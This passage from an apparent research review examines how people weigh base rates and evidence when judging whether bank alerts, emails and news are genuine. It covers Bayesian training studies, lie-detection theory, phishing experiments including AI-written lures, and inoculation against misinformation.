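Many of the wrong answers came from ignoring the evidence rather than the base rate. In the first experiment, on a genetic test for diabetes, at least 70 of the 198 people who read the older wording repeated the base rate of 1%. They were almost right, because the test was so poor that a positive result raised the chance of diabetes only to 1.9%. Ignoring evidence does little harm when it is weak, and good writing is now weak evidence that a message is genuine. Ignoring strong evidence does more harm, since a customer who considered only the base rate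 would think that the alert supplying its own phone number had a 25% chance of being genuine, when the chance is about 2%.

### Training people to do it themselves

Messages from banks and fraudsters do not present information as counts, so readers would have to convert it themselves. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tried to teach this with computer tutorials in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001). Rule training showed people how to find the percentages in a problem and insert them into Bayes' formula, while representation training showed them how to turn the percentages into counts, which they marked on a grid of symbols or wrote into a tree diagram.

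All the courses helped, and both approaches worked about equally well on new problems. But representation training had a larger immediate effect, and its benefits lasted better over the following weeks or months. Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage (2002) compared similar courses in a classroom and again found a clear advantage for representation training on a test months later.

Psychologists disagree about why teaching people to reason with counts of cases works. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that human minds evolved to handle counts. Sirota and colleagues argued in 2015 that learners come to picture groups inside larger groups, and that counts help only because they evoke this picture. If Sirota and colleagues are right, a course on scams could teach people to see genuine alerts as a small part of all the alerts sent in a bank's name, and need not spend much time on arithmetic.

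A much larger German study separates the effect of counts from the effect of diagrams. Steib, Büchter and colleagues, in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, randomly assigned 515 law and medical students to one of four computer courses or to a group with no course. The courses took 32 minutes on average. One taught natural frequencies without a diagram. Another used the probability tree familiar from German schools, whose branches carry percentages. The other two combined natural frequencies with a diagram:

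- A double tree divides the whole population into ill and healthy people, divides each of those by test result, and then joins the branches again to show everyone who tested positive and everyone who tested negative.
- A unit square represents the whole population as a square and each group as a rectangle of proportionate size.

The students took tests before the course, straight after it and about eight weeks later. Every problem gave its figures as percentages, without a diagram, and an answer counted as correct only if it was within half a percentage point. Students got about 15% of the problems right before the course. The results given here for the two later tests are the researchers' estimates for a student with average school grades in mathematics.

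| Course | Correct straight after | Correct eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 25% |
| Natural frequencies, no diagram | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square with natural frequencies | 54% | 33% |
| Probability tree with percentages | 58% | 38% |
| Double tree with natural frequencies | 72% | 57% |

Students who had no course improved too, perhaps because two of the questions appeared in all three tests. Students who learned natural frequencies without a diagram were 30 percentage points ahead of them straight after the course, but 9 points ahead eight weeks later. Students who learned the double tree were 46 points ahead at first and 32 points ahead after eight weeks.

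The double tree probably did better than the unit square because students could remember how to draw it. They could make notes during the tests, and after eight weeks half of those who had learned the double tree still drew one with counts, compared with 22% for the unit square. But drawing a diagram is not enough if it contains the wrong numbers. After eight weeks 78% of the students who had learned the probability tree could still draw it, yet their scores had fallen by 20 points.

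After training, law students solved medical problems, and medical students solved legal ones, about as well as problems from their own field, but all of these problems had the same structure, with one piece of evidence and three percentages. Students with better mathematics grades gained more from most of the courses. The exception was the double-tree course, which helped weaker and stronger students about equally, at least straight after training.

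The students gained the equivalent of discernment rather than suspicion. The correct answers in Steib and colleagues' tests ranged from about 4% to more than 99%, so students who had merely learned to give lower figures would not have improved.

### Advice from a skewed AI tool

People may also neglect a base rate they know if a source keeps misrepresenting it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 British adults to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants had read that dengue is very rare in Europe. For each patient, they saw a list of symptoms, made a judgement, read an AI tool's advice and could then change their judgement.

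Each participant judged 60 patients with the help of one tool and 60 with another. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of cases of each disease. About 90% of the other tool's training cases were dengue, a skew called class imbalance, so it suggested dengue far too often. The researchers chose the patients so that each tool was correct for exactly half of them.

Participants trusted the skewed tool less. When their first judgement was wrong and the tool was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time on average with the balanced tool but 12% of the time with the skewed one. When their first judgement was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time with the skewed tool and 58% with the balanced one. This looks like a general suspicion of the skewed tool, since they rejected its good advice along with the bad.

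Their suspicion did not fully protect them. Advice from the balanced tool cut their odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the skewed tool raised those odds by more than half. As the trials went on, participants using the skewed tool also began to choose dengue more often before seeing its advice. They seem to have learned a false base rate from it, even though they had read the true one at the start.

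The experiment was small, with 46 participants, and the researchers decided to look for changes over time only after registering their plan. The balanced set of patients was also unrealistic. It contained about as many cases of dengue as of colds, so a participant who followed the true base rates would have misdiagnosed many of the patients. The drift towards dengue is therefore better evidence that repeated advice can shift people's expectations than that it made their diagnoses worse.

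### From word problems to real messages

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told participants the base rate. But a bank customer who receives an alert has to know or guess what share of alerts are fake, and an error in that estimate can lead to the wrong conclusion even if the customer combines the figures correctly.

Real messages also contain more than one clue. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, noted that earlier research had used a single yes-or-no clue to decide between two possibilities. They found that natural frequencies also help in more complicated cases, but a customer weighing a text's sender, timing, link and request has no table of counts to work from.

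The German students knew that they were solving probability problems, and had paper and time to draw a tree diagram. Someone who gets a text about a blocked card while paying at a supermarket has to notice, unprompted, that there is anything to work out. A test cannot measure how often people would notice this if they know they are being tested.

The experiments, though, required more precision than a customer needs to deal with a possible scam, where the answer doesn't have to be correct to half a percentage point. Someone who made the typical mistake in the taxicab problem and thought an alert 80% likely to be genuine, rather than 41%, should still ring the bank. A course could therefore protect people without teaching them to calculate, if it got them to think about base rates and then check whether the message is genuine.

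The witness in the taxicab problem was honest and made mistakes at a rate the court had measured, whereas fraudsters lie and adapt. A student who does well on problems about medical tests has shown that they can weigh evidence from a source with fixed error rates. Researchers have to use deceptive messages to test whether the student can do the same with a source that is trying to fool them.

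## Experiments on how people judge suspicious messages

Lie detection research has long tested how people judge sources that try to fool them. In a typical experiment, people hear or read statements, half of them false, and say which ones they believe. Timothy Levine, an American communication researcher, has run such experiments for more than thirty years. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, a summary of his research, he puts average accuracy at just under 54%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

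### Believing by default

The average hides a large difference between truths and lies. People in Levine's experiments always judged more than half of the statements honest, so they were right more often about truths than about lies. Levine and his colleague Hee Sun Park turned this into a formula:

overall accuracy = (share of truths believed × share of messages that are true) + (share of lies caught × share of messages that are lies)

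A reader who believes 80% of true messages and catches 35% of lies would judge 57.5% of messages correctly if half of them were lies (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.50). If only 1% were lies, the reader would be right about 80% of the time.

| Share of messages that are lies | Reader's overall accuracy | Accuracy of someone who believes everything | Chance that a message the reader rejects is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
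| 50% | 57.5% | 50% | 64% |
| 20% | 71% | 80% | 30% |
| 1% | 80% | 99% | 2% |

The reader tells truths from lies equally well in every row, with a discernment of d′ = −0.39 + 0.84, or about 0.46. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well people can protect themselves. If 1% of messages are lies, someone who believes everything is right 99% of the time but falls for every scam.

Levine, Clare and colleagues, in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, tested the formula in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. They varied the share of honest messages, and accuracy rose linearly with it. Judges who took part in the conversation did no better or worse than those who only watched. Supporters of a rival account, interpersonal deception theory, think that people do sense whether others are being honest, and the two sides have argued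 this in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* (2015) and *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*. The dispute matters more for frauds that involve weeks of conversation than for a single text.

Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and until then it does not occur to them that they might be hearing a lie. Sperber and colleagues, by contrast, think people stay somewhat alert all the time. Levine thinks believing others by default is sensible because most people are honest most of the time and communication could not work without it. He also thinks that watching for signs of lying makes people worse judges, since how honest someone seems has little to do with how honest they are. Outside the laboratory, people discover most lies later, through a confession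 or evidence that contradicts what they heard.

If Levine is right, a customer could know exactly how many bank alerts are fake and never use the figure, because nothing about a well-written alert prompts them to. Bad spelling used to be one such prompt. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies the theory to AI, starting with students who handed in references that did not exist. He regards fact-checking as the best way to find out whether something is true, but people don't think to do it without a trigger.

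The theory also explains why laboratory tests can overstate how well people spot fake emails, since asking whether an email is genuine is itself a trigger for suspicion. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of phishing detection, lists further problems with its own design. Participants knew the purpose of the research and had unlimited time, and half of the emails were phishing, because a realistic share would have required showing them far more emails.

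### Context when the cues are weak

Street (2015) argues in *ALIED* (short for "adaptive lie detector") that people do not believe statements by default. In his account, the less they can learn from a statement itself, such as from how detailed it is, the more they rely on general knowledge, such as "salespeople often lie to me". Since most people usually tell the truth, this normally inclines them to believe. When they expect lies, as police officers do, they lean towards disbelief, and can do so just as quickly and effortlessly. Street argues that this would be impossible if the mind had to begin by believing.

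His account closely resembles Bayes' rule, in which the prior decides the answer when the likelihood ratio is 1. But he stresses that a sensible guess need not be accurate, because its accuracy depends on whether people have the right idea of how common lying is. He also criticises truth-default theory for leaving its list of triggers open, since anything that makes someone suspicious can then count as a trigger. He acknowledged that researchers had not yet tested several of his own account's numerical predictions.

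If Street is right, training may only need to correct people's idea of how common fakes are, because they will fall back on it when a message's wording tells them little. If Levine is right, people also need something to make them stop and think. Street's view also depends on people noticing that the wording tells them little. Kahneman and Tversky's participants did not notice this about the description of Dick they were given, and ignored the base rate.

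Street describes experiments by Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010), in which people judged statements about a crime. Those who knew some facts about the crime, such as where it happened and what the thief took, were better at detecting lies, but only if the researchers encouraged them to pay attention to those facts. A bank customer who knows that banks never ask for passwords by text may likewise need a reminder to use that knowledge.

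Knowing why someone might lie can help even more. In an experiment by Bond and colleagues that Street also describes, people who knew the motive behind a statement judged almost perfectly whether it was true, but the researchers had designed the experiment so that the motive always revealed the answer. Asking about motives should help with the supplement company's chatbot. It helps less with a fake bank alert, because the fraudster appears to want the same thing as a real bank.

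Questioning the sender has limited value. Levine describes a probing effect, in which people who hear a speaker being questioned become more likely to believe the speaker but no better at judging whether the speaker is honest. Well-chosen questions can improve accuracy, but a customer who replies to a text by asking whether it is really from the bank may become more confident without judging the text more accurately.

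### Telling people how many emails are phishing

In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (2016), Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis tested whether it helps to tell people the base rate, meaning the share of emails that are phishing. They recruited 152 Americans online, showed them a cartoon about phishing, and had them play an employee of a fictional company and judge 38 emails in her inbox, half of them phishing. They told only some participants the base rate.

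The main results were the same either way. *Better Beware* (2019), a later analysis of the same data, reports that participants recognised 56% of the phishing emails and 77% of the genuine ones. These averages give a d′ of about 0.9.

This is weak evidence against teaching base rates. Participants who had just seen a cartoon about phishing and had to say whether each email was phishing probably expected many phishing emails anyway. The disclosed figure was also artificial, since the researchers estimated that less than 1% of real emails are phishing.

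A more basic problem is that a single base rate for a whole inbox can't help anyone tell two emails apart. It can make a reader more or less suspicious of all of them, but it doesn't improve discernment. Base rates improve discernment when they differ between kinds of message. As an invented example, suppose someone receives 100 texts about parcels, of which 60 are fake, and 100 appointment reminders, of which 2 are fake. Being told that 62 of the 200 texts are fake gives no clue about which ones. But a reader who knows both rates could reject every parcel text and accept every reminder, judging only by the type of message. They would catch 60 of the 62 fakes and wrongly reject 40 of the 138 genuine texts, a d′ of about 2.4. They could then recover those 40 by checking the parcel texts on the courier's own website.

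Canfield and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in their answers. Across this experiment and a second one with 98 people, average confidence was 85% and average accuracy was 67%. When participants were 90% to 99% sure about a phishing email, they were right only 56% of the time. Individual phishing emails fooled between 15% and 85% of participants, but average confidence was between 80% and 90% for nearly all of these emails.

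Advice to check when in doubt would therefore fail against the most deceptive emails, because the people they fool feel no doubt. A fixed rule, such as phoning before any large payment to a new account, avoids this problem.

Fear of phishing appeared to make people more suspicious of emails in general rather than better at identifying phishing. Participants who thought that falling for phishing would have worse consequences had more accurate confidence in their answers about phishing emails, but less accurate confidence about genuine ones. The researchers attribute this to a general readiness to call emails phishing. That readiness could be strong enough that people marked an email as phishing even when it asked them to mark it as not phishing. The researchers had included this email as an attention check, but so many participants marked it as phishing that they dropped the check.

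People who do well in such a test may not be safer. The 98 people in the second experiment had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. Canfield et al. (2017), in *Replication*, found no relationship between how well the participants detected phishing and whether their computers held malicious software or files or had visited malicious sites. The 2019 analysis found fewer malicious files among people whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones, but the link was weak. Of the 93 computers with usable data, 84 had malicious files, which left little variation to explain.

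### When fakes are rare

People in real life see far less phishing than Kelly Harmon did, and this could make them worse at spotting it. Some relaxation would be reasonable. By Bayes' rule, a reader should reject a message when the evidence for its being fake has a likelihood ratio greater than

(share genuine ÷ share fake) × (cost of rejecting a genuine message ÷ cost of obeying a fake one)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 1 when half of the messages are fake and 99 when 1% are. In the earlier bank example, where obeying a fake alert costs £2,000 and ignoring a genuine one costs £100, the threshold for 1% fakes falls to about 5. A reader who misses more fakes when they are rare may only be applying a higher threshold, but a drop in their discernment would be a more serious problem.

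In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox" because better spam filters, by reducing the number of attacks people see, make people more likely to miss the ones that get through.

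Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that people can become worse at telling phishing from legitimate emails when phishing is rare. In another experiment, a heavier email load made people less accurate when half of the emails were phishing. Participants detected phishing at close to chance in all three experiments.

Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, a master's thesis at San José State University, tried to replicate the effect with real emails, and more of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails participants saw. The four groups did not differ significantly in discernment, suspicion or how many phishing emails they missed. Rarity could still have an effect, because at a 1% rate each participant sees very few phishing emails, so the results are bound to be noisy.

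People might even become more suspicious when phishing is rare. Steves, Greene and Theofanos, whose phishing scale appears below, point to experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare. If the same happened with email, people would raise more false alarms as phishing declined.

Because these results conflict, teaching people the overall base rate is risky. Fewer than 1% of emails are phishing, but someone who learns this might become less alert to the ones that are. The share of phishing among emails that ask for a password is more useful to know, and is probably much higher.

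### Plausibility, prose and layout

One experiment separated the plausibility of an email's story from the quality of its writing. Participants judged whether spam emails had awkward prose, an abnormal layout or an implausible premise, considering two of these features at a time. They were most accurate when both features were normal or both were abnormal. In most cases, a fault in one feature made participants better at noticing a fault in the other and more willing to report one.

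If this applies to everyday messages, AI's faultless writing not only removes bad writing as a clue but may also make an implausible story harder to notice. However, participants were classifying the features of spam, rather than deciding which emails to trust in a mixture of spam and genuine ones.

More recent work suggests that people pay more attention to appearance than to plausibility. In *Surface vs semantic feature priority in phishing email judgments*, Bohil (2026) had 58 people rate 50 emails on how authentic and dangerous they seemed and how noticeable five features were. Of the statistical models he compared, the one that explained people's judgements most economically used only two visible features, an abnormal structure and links urging the reader to act. It did better than a model based on plausibility, personalisation and offers that seemed too generous. It classified authenticity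 ratings as low, medium or high with 65% accuracy, which leaves much of people's judgement unexplained.

In *Forest or trees?*, Conway, Yu and colleagues (2025) tracked what 87 participants looked at by making them click on each part of an email to see it. With genuine emails, people who spent longer on the sign-off were more accurate, and those who spent longer on the logo and greeting were less accurate. With phishing emails, no pattern of clicks was associated with correct answers, and people who checked the sender's address did not identify more of them. The researchers suggest that people may judge a phishing email as a whole, but this is a guess to explain the lack of a pattern.

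The way a message is displayed can still help. In 2017, Nicholson, Coventry and Briggs highlighted the sender's details in emails, and people detected more phishing without becoming more suspicious in general. Checking the address did not help in Conway and colleagues' experiment. The difference may be that highlighting reaches everyone, including people who would not have thought to look.

Laboratory experiments also make it harder to reason from prior plausibility. The people Wash and his colleagues surveyed relied on what they were expecting, but a participant pretending to be Kelly Harmon does not know whether she was expecting a voicemail or had just ordered a printer. Participants may therefore rely on appearance more than they would in their own inboxes.

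People often read their own email while doing something else. Binghamton University reports research in which people sometimes became much worse at detecting phishing while multitasking. Messages that threatened the recipient with a loss were the hardest to detect, and short reminders helped.

### Lures that fit the recipient's job

A lure can also succeed because its premise is plausible to the recipient. In *A Phish Scale*, Steves, Greene and Theofanos of the American standards agency NIST describe a way to estimate how hard a phishing email is to detect. An assessor counts the email's cues, such as spelling mistakes, odd links, outdated logos and time pressure, and rates how well its premise fits the recipients' work.

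| Cues in the email | Premise fits the job well | Fits moderately | Fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

The researchers gave the premise more weight than the cues because of evidence from phishing exercises that NIST had run over four and a half years. In one exercise, employees received emails about a fake unpaid invoice, all with the same cues. Those who had nothing to do with invoices tended to notice what was wrong with the email, while those who paid invoices concentrated on what made it convincing and ignored or discounted the suspicious details.

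The scale is based largely on informed judgement. Its ratings agreed well with click rates in the first seven exercises where the researchers applied it, and employers have since used it to grade the lures in training trials. It also suggests how AI makes phishing harder to detect. A chatbot can remove most of the errors from a lure, which moves it into the top row, and tailoring it to the recipient's job moves it to the left.

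As with the fake email from the builder, the fraudster benefits if the accounts clerk asks only whether the story is likely, because clerks receive genuine invoices every day. A clerk who pays only invoices that match a colleague's order does not need to judge the email.

### Lures written by AI

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities. The share who clicked the link was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails written by an AI system that had researched each recipient online, and 56% for emails written by AI with some human help. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the models it used, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old.

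The gap between 12% and 54% reflects more than good prose, because the AI emails contained details about the recipient's work and interests, which the ordinary scam did not. Each group had about 25 people, so a single click changed its rate by about four percentage points. The volunteers had also signed up to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing emails, so a message from a stranger was more plausible to them than it would be to most phishing targets.

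*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 9,000 people at a large university received phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the university. The AI-written emails worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares AI-written emails based on people's public social media posts with phishing emails from the archives of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Participants rated the AI emails as more realistic on average (4.17 against 3.77) and less suspicious. Among 35 AI-written emails, the more personalised ones seemed less suspicious (correlation of −0.49), as did those with a more credible sender (−0.44).

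Personal details are therefore likely to lose their value as evidence, as good writing has. When a fraudster had to research each victim by hand, an email that mentioned the recipient's job and last holiday was more likely to come from someone who knew them. If software can collect such details from public posts for thousands of people, those details have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Private details, such as an order number, remain better evidence unless someone has stolen them.

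In a small pilot study at Brigham Young University, which the email-security company Paubox described in 2026, 25 volunteers each sorted twelve text messages written for them, six by GPT-4 and six by students on a course about deception. Volunteers indicated that they would click on 28% of the AI messages and 21% of the students' messages. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, even though reviewers had already thrown out about a third of the students' attempts. The volunteers were predicting their behaviour from printed cards and might act differently on a phone.

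The subject of the messages mattered more than who wrote them. Volunteers would have clicked on 38% of the messages about their jobs, compared with 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about their social media activity. This pattern agrees with the Phish Scale. One volunteer, a banker, said that a message looked exactly like the fraud alerts they received at work.

The volunteers also guessed which messages AI had written, and were right 52% of the time. They had contradictory theories about how to tell, and some thought that perfect grammar was a sign of a machine. Even knowing that AI wrote a message would be at best weak evidence of fraud, because honest companies also use AI to write to customers and criminals can write scams by hand.

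Volunteers did better when a message contradicted something they knew. One rejected a message because it named a colleague who did not exist, and another, who had given up dancing, put an invitation to dance at the bottom of the pile. Both reasoned from prior knowledge, without training. But they could do this only because the messages contained mistakes, which a fraudster with accurate information would have avoided.

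### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have taught people how often particular kinds of message are fake and then tested them on a mix of genuine and fake ones. Canfield and colleagues gave people only one figure for the whole inbox. Blair, Levine and Shaw gave people useful context about a crime, but not about how often people lie in such cases.

Participants in such an experiment could act as customers of an imaginary bank and courier, with enough background to know which messages to expect. One group would learn what share of all their messages were fake. Another would learn the share of fakes among each kind of message and what genuine senders ask for. A third would see only a general warning about fraud. The overall figure and the warning should mainly change suspicion. If the defence works, the figures for each kind of message should raise discernment.

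The researchers could also test whether Street or Levine is closer to the truth. They would make all the messages fluent for half of the participants and leave clumsy writing in some of the fakes for the other half. Street's account implies that the figures should influence people more when the writing contains no clues. To test Levine's account, the researchers would have some participants use the messages in ordinary office work, without mentioning fraud during the task. If he is right, people who had learned the figures would often fail to use them.

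## Experiments on inoculation and source checking against misinformation

That experiment is missing, but psychologists have trained tens of thousands of people to resist false news, and have tested many of them on true and false items together. Most of this training is inoculation. In the 1960s the American psychologist William McGuire found that people defended a belief better after seeing weak arguments against it, along with replies, than after reading only arguments in its favour. McGuire's method protected one belief at a time, but researchers now often teach people to recognise techniques that many false claims share.

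### Learning to spot a technique

Researchers deliver inoculation as texts, games or videos. Texts usually deal with a single claim. Readers learn that someone may try to mislead them about climate science, for example, and why the misleading claim is wrong. In the browser game *Bad News*, players learn six techniques, including polarisation and conspiratorial reasoning, by spreading misinformation on an imaginary social network. Each video explains one technique, sometimes in under 20 seconds, and can run as an advert.

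Recognising a manipulation technique is different from judging how likely a claim is. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, describe an Instagram advert that used an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", to help viewers recognise fearmongering. Someone reasoning from prior plausibility would ask how likely it is that yoga causes cancer, and would have the same doubts about "Study finds higher cancer rates in people who practise yoga". A chatbot can quickly rewrite the first headline as the second, and a reader who looks only for fearmongering would then find nothing wrong.

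### Better judgement or more doubt

Even without training, people are fairly good at telling true news from false. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in total. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. This tendency to doubt headlines contrasts with lie-detection experiments, where people lean towards belief, and may arise because being asked to rate headlines puts people on guard.

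Early studies of inoculation games compared only average ratings, so they could not show whether players had merely become more suspicious. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves to reanalyse five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. Suppose players rate the reliability of each headline from 1 to 7. An analyst first treats only ratings of 1 as rejections and counts how many false and how many true headlines a player rejected, then does the same with ratings of 1 and 2, and so on up the scale. Plotted together, these pairs of numbers form a curve. The better the player tells true headlines from false ones, the further the curve bows from the diagonal, however suspicious the player is in general. ROC analysis also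 avoids the assumption behind d′ that people's impressions of true and false items vary by the same amount.

When the true and false items were comparable, players gained no discernment and answered "false" more often to both. They may have demanded stronger evidence before believing a headline, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that the same pattern would appear if the game made every headline look less true. Stafford also describes an independent experiment by Hoes and colleagues (2024) that again found more scepticism without more discernment.

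Supporters of inoculation answered with the pooled analysis by Simchon and colleagues, who found that inoculation improved discernment without adding suspicion. A different team reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a network meta-analysis. This method lets researchers compare several kinds of training even if no experiment has tested them against each other, as long as each has been compared with a shared alternative such as no training.

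| | Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Simchon and colleagues | Network meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 5 studies of two games | 33 experiments with games and videos | 30 experiments on inoculation and six other approaches |
| Method | ROC curves | One Bayesian model covering all the experiments | d′ and c for each participant, then comparisons between approaches |
| Effect of inoculation on discernment | None | Better | None |
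| Effect of inoculation on suspicion | More | None | Slightly more |

The network meta-analysis had 30,530 participants in total, but it is weaker evidence about inoculation than a sample of that size would normally provide. Only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main comparison had received inoculation, according to its supporting tables. The larger total also includes pre-training tests and follow-ups. In the main comparison, inoculation changed d′ by 0.002, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.14, so the data are consistent with a small gain, a small loss or no effect. The shift towards suspicion was 0.10. With a shift of that size, someone who rejects 60 of 100 false items and 20 of 100 true ones would instead reject 64 and 23.

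Media literacy training, given to 5,015 people, increased suspicion by the same amount and raised d′ by 0.08, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Paying participants to be accurate was the only approach that clearly improved discernment. It raised d′ by 0.20 and left suspicion almost unchanged, so the same person would reject 63 false items and 17 true ones. Payment teaches people nothing about news, so they seem to have some ability to tell true from false that they do not normally use. A course may therefore help partly by getting them to use it.

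Measured effects also depend on how analysts code ratings. To calculate d′, the network meta-analysis converted ratings into "true" or "false" answers. It treated midpoint ratings, such as 4 on a seven-point scale, as missing and excluded participants with missing values, which removed about 28% of the sample across all studies. A check limited to scales without a midpoint included no inoculation data. Binary coding also discards changes in confidence, which ROC curves preserve. For example, someone who rates a false headline 3 before training and 1 afterwards shows no improvement under binary coding, although their correct judgement has become firmer.

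### What the test items reward

Differences in the test headlines may matter more than differences in method. Inoculation researchers often test people on manipulative and neutral posts, while their critics test whether people can tell true claims from false ones. The two tests measure the same thing only if false claims are usually the manipulative ones.

An invented example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a course teaches people to reject every item that uses emotional language, and they follow the rule without error. They then take three tests, each with 100 false and 100 true items.

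| Test | False items with emotional language | True items with emotional language | Discernment (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items chosen to illustrate the technique | 90 | 10 | 2.56 |
| A mixture closer to ordinary news | 50 | 40 | 0.25 |
| False items rewritten calmly by a chatbot | 20 | 40 | −0.59 |

The course and the students are the same in each row, but the students look like experts in the first test, do barely better than guessing in the second, and do worse than guessing in the third. A researcher could combine dozens of experiments like the first and get a very precise estimate of how well people learned the technique, without finding out whether they could recognise false claims outside the experiments.

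Stafford cautions that the 33 experiments may share this kind of flaw. He suggests that their false items might all carry clear but unrealistic signs of being false, though he has no evidence that they do.

Where training does improve discernment, the gain can be narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, participants who had learned to think about accuracy became slightly better, by 0.11 standard deviations, at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action. Their judgements of true statements did not change meaningfully, so they had not become more suspicious in general. This improvement was found only in exploratory analyses.

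Feedback may be more useful than another technique. When researchers added exercises to *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*, and told players whether their answers were right, players became better at telling real news from false news, mainly because they recognised more of the real news.

Other meta-analyses don't settle whether inoculation improves discernment or only makes people more suspicious. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that inoculated people rated false information 0.36 standard deviations less credible and real information 0.20 more credible. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rated both less credible. But inoculation did not reduce people's intention to share misinformation. A newer meta-analysis, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*,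 covers 85,373 people in 40 studies, but it measures only the credibility and intended sharing of misleading content, so it can't separate discernment from suspicion.

Pfänder and Altay have planned a more suitable comparison. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), which they registered before collecting the data, sets out a plan to reanalyse individual answers from many laboratories and estimate d′ and c separately for each experiment. They will publish the list of studies before analysing them, so that they cannot choose studies by their results. They also plan to compare news that suits participants' politics with news that does not, which would show whether training reduces myside bias. Their *Literature Search* page draws on several reviews, including some published in 2025. Like the network meta-analysis, their plan treats midpoint ratings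 as missing, so any disagreement caused by this choice could remain.

### How quickly the effects fade

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants, which followed people for about a month after inoculation. Some participants had a second session, or booster, after eight or nine days. The table gives the advantage of inoculated people over untrained ones in standard deviations.

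| Training | Outcome | Straight after | 8 or 9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | Doubt about misleading posts | 0.78 | 0.24 (may be chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video about emotional language | Telling manipulative posts from neutral ones | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

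The rows report different outcomes, so the larger numbers for the text and the game do not show that they work better than the video. In the first experiment, participants read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Those who had not read the inoculation text lowered their estimate of the scientific consensus from 84% to 80%, while those who had read it raised theirs from 85% to 92%. The text protected people against one false claim and was easier to remember than a set of general techniques. In the second experiment, the researchers measured only whether players found misleading posts less reliable, which would also have happened if they had become suspicious of all posts. Only the outcome in the third row is a measure of a kind of discernment, and the training's initial effect was the smallest there.

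The effects of the text and the game faded fastest in the first days, much as people forget other things they learn. Maertens and colleagues found no sign that inoculation grew stronger for a while first, as some researchers had expected. How much people remembered was the best predictor of how well the effects lasted. Motivation mattered mainly because it helped people remember.

For someone designing a course, the video's boosters suggest that reminding people how to spot manipulation helps more than warning them about it. One group watched a second video that explained again how to spot emotional manipulation but did not warn them about the threat of misinformation. Another group watched a video that gave only the warning. A month after the original lesson, the first group's advantage was 0.44 and the second group's was 0.26, barely more than the 0.23 of people who had no booster. The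 warning did not leave people more motivated to protect themselves either. If the same is true of fraud, a reminder about what a bank never asks for should help more than another frightening story.

Taking a test also seems to work as a booster, and participants in the last experiment took one immediately after the first video. People who watch a video once and are never tested may therefore forget sooner. Maertens and colleagues report that, without a booster, the effects of games and videos lost statistical significance within two weeks, although they accept that a smaller effect may have remained.

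### On social media

In 2022 Roozenbeek and colleagues ran inoculation videos as YouTube adverts and, within 24 hours, asked some viewers a question to test whether they recognised the manipulation technique. Viewers recognised it about 5% to 10% more often than people who had not seen the videos. Google has since shown videos of this kind to hundreds of millions of people.

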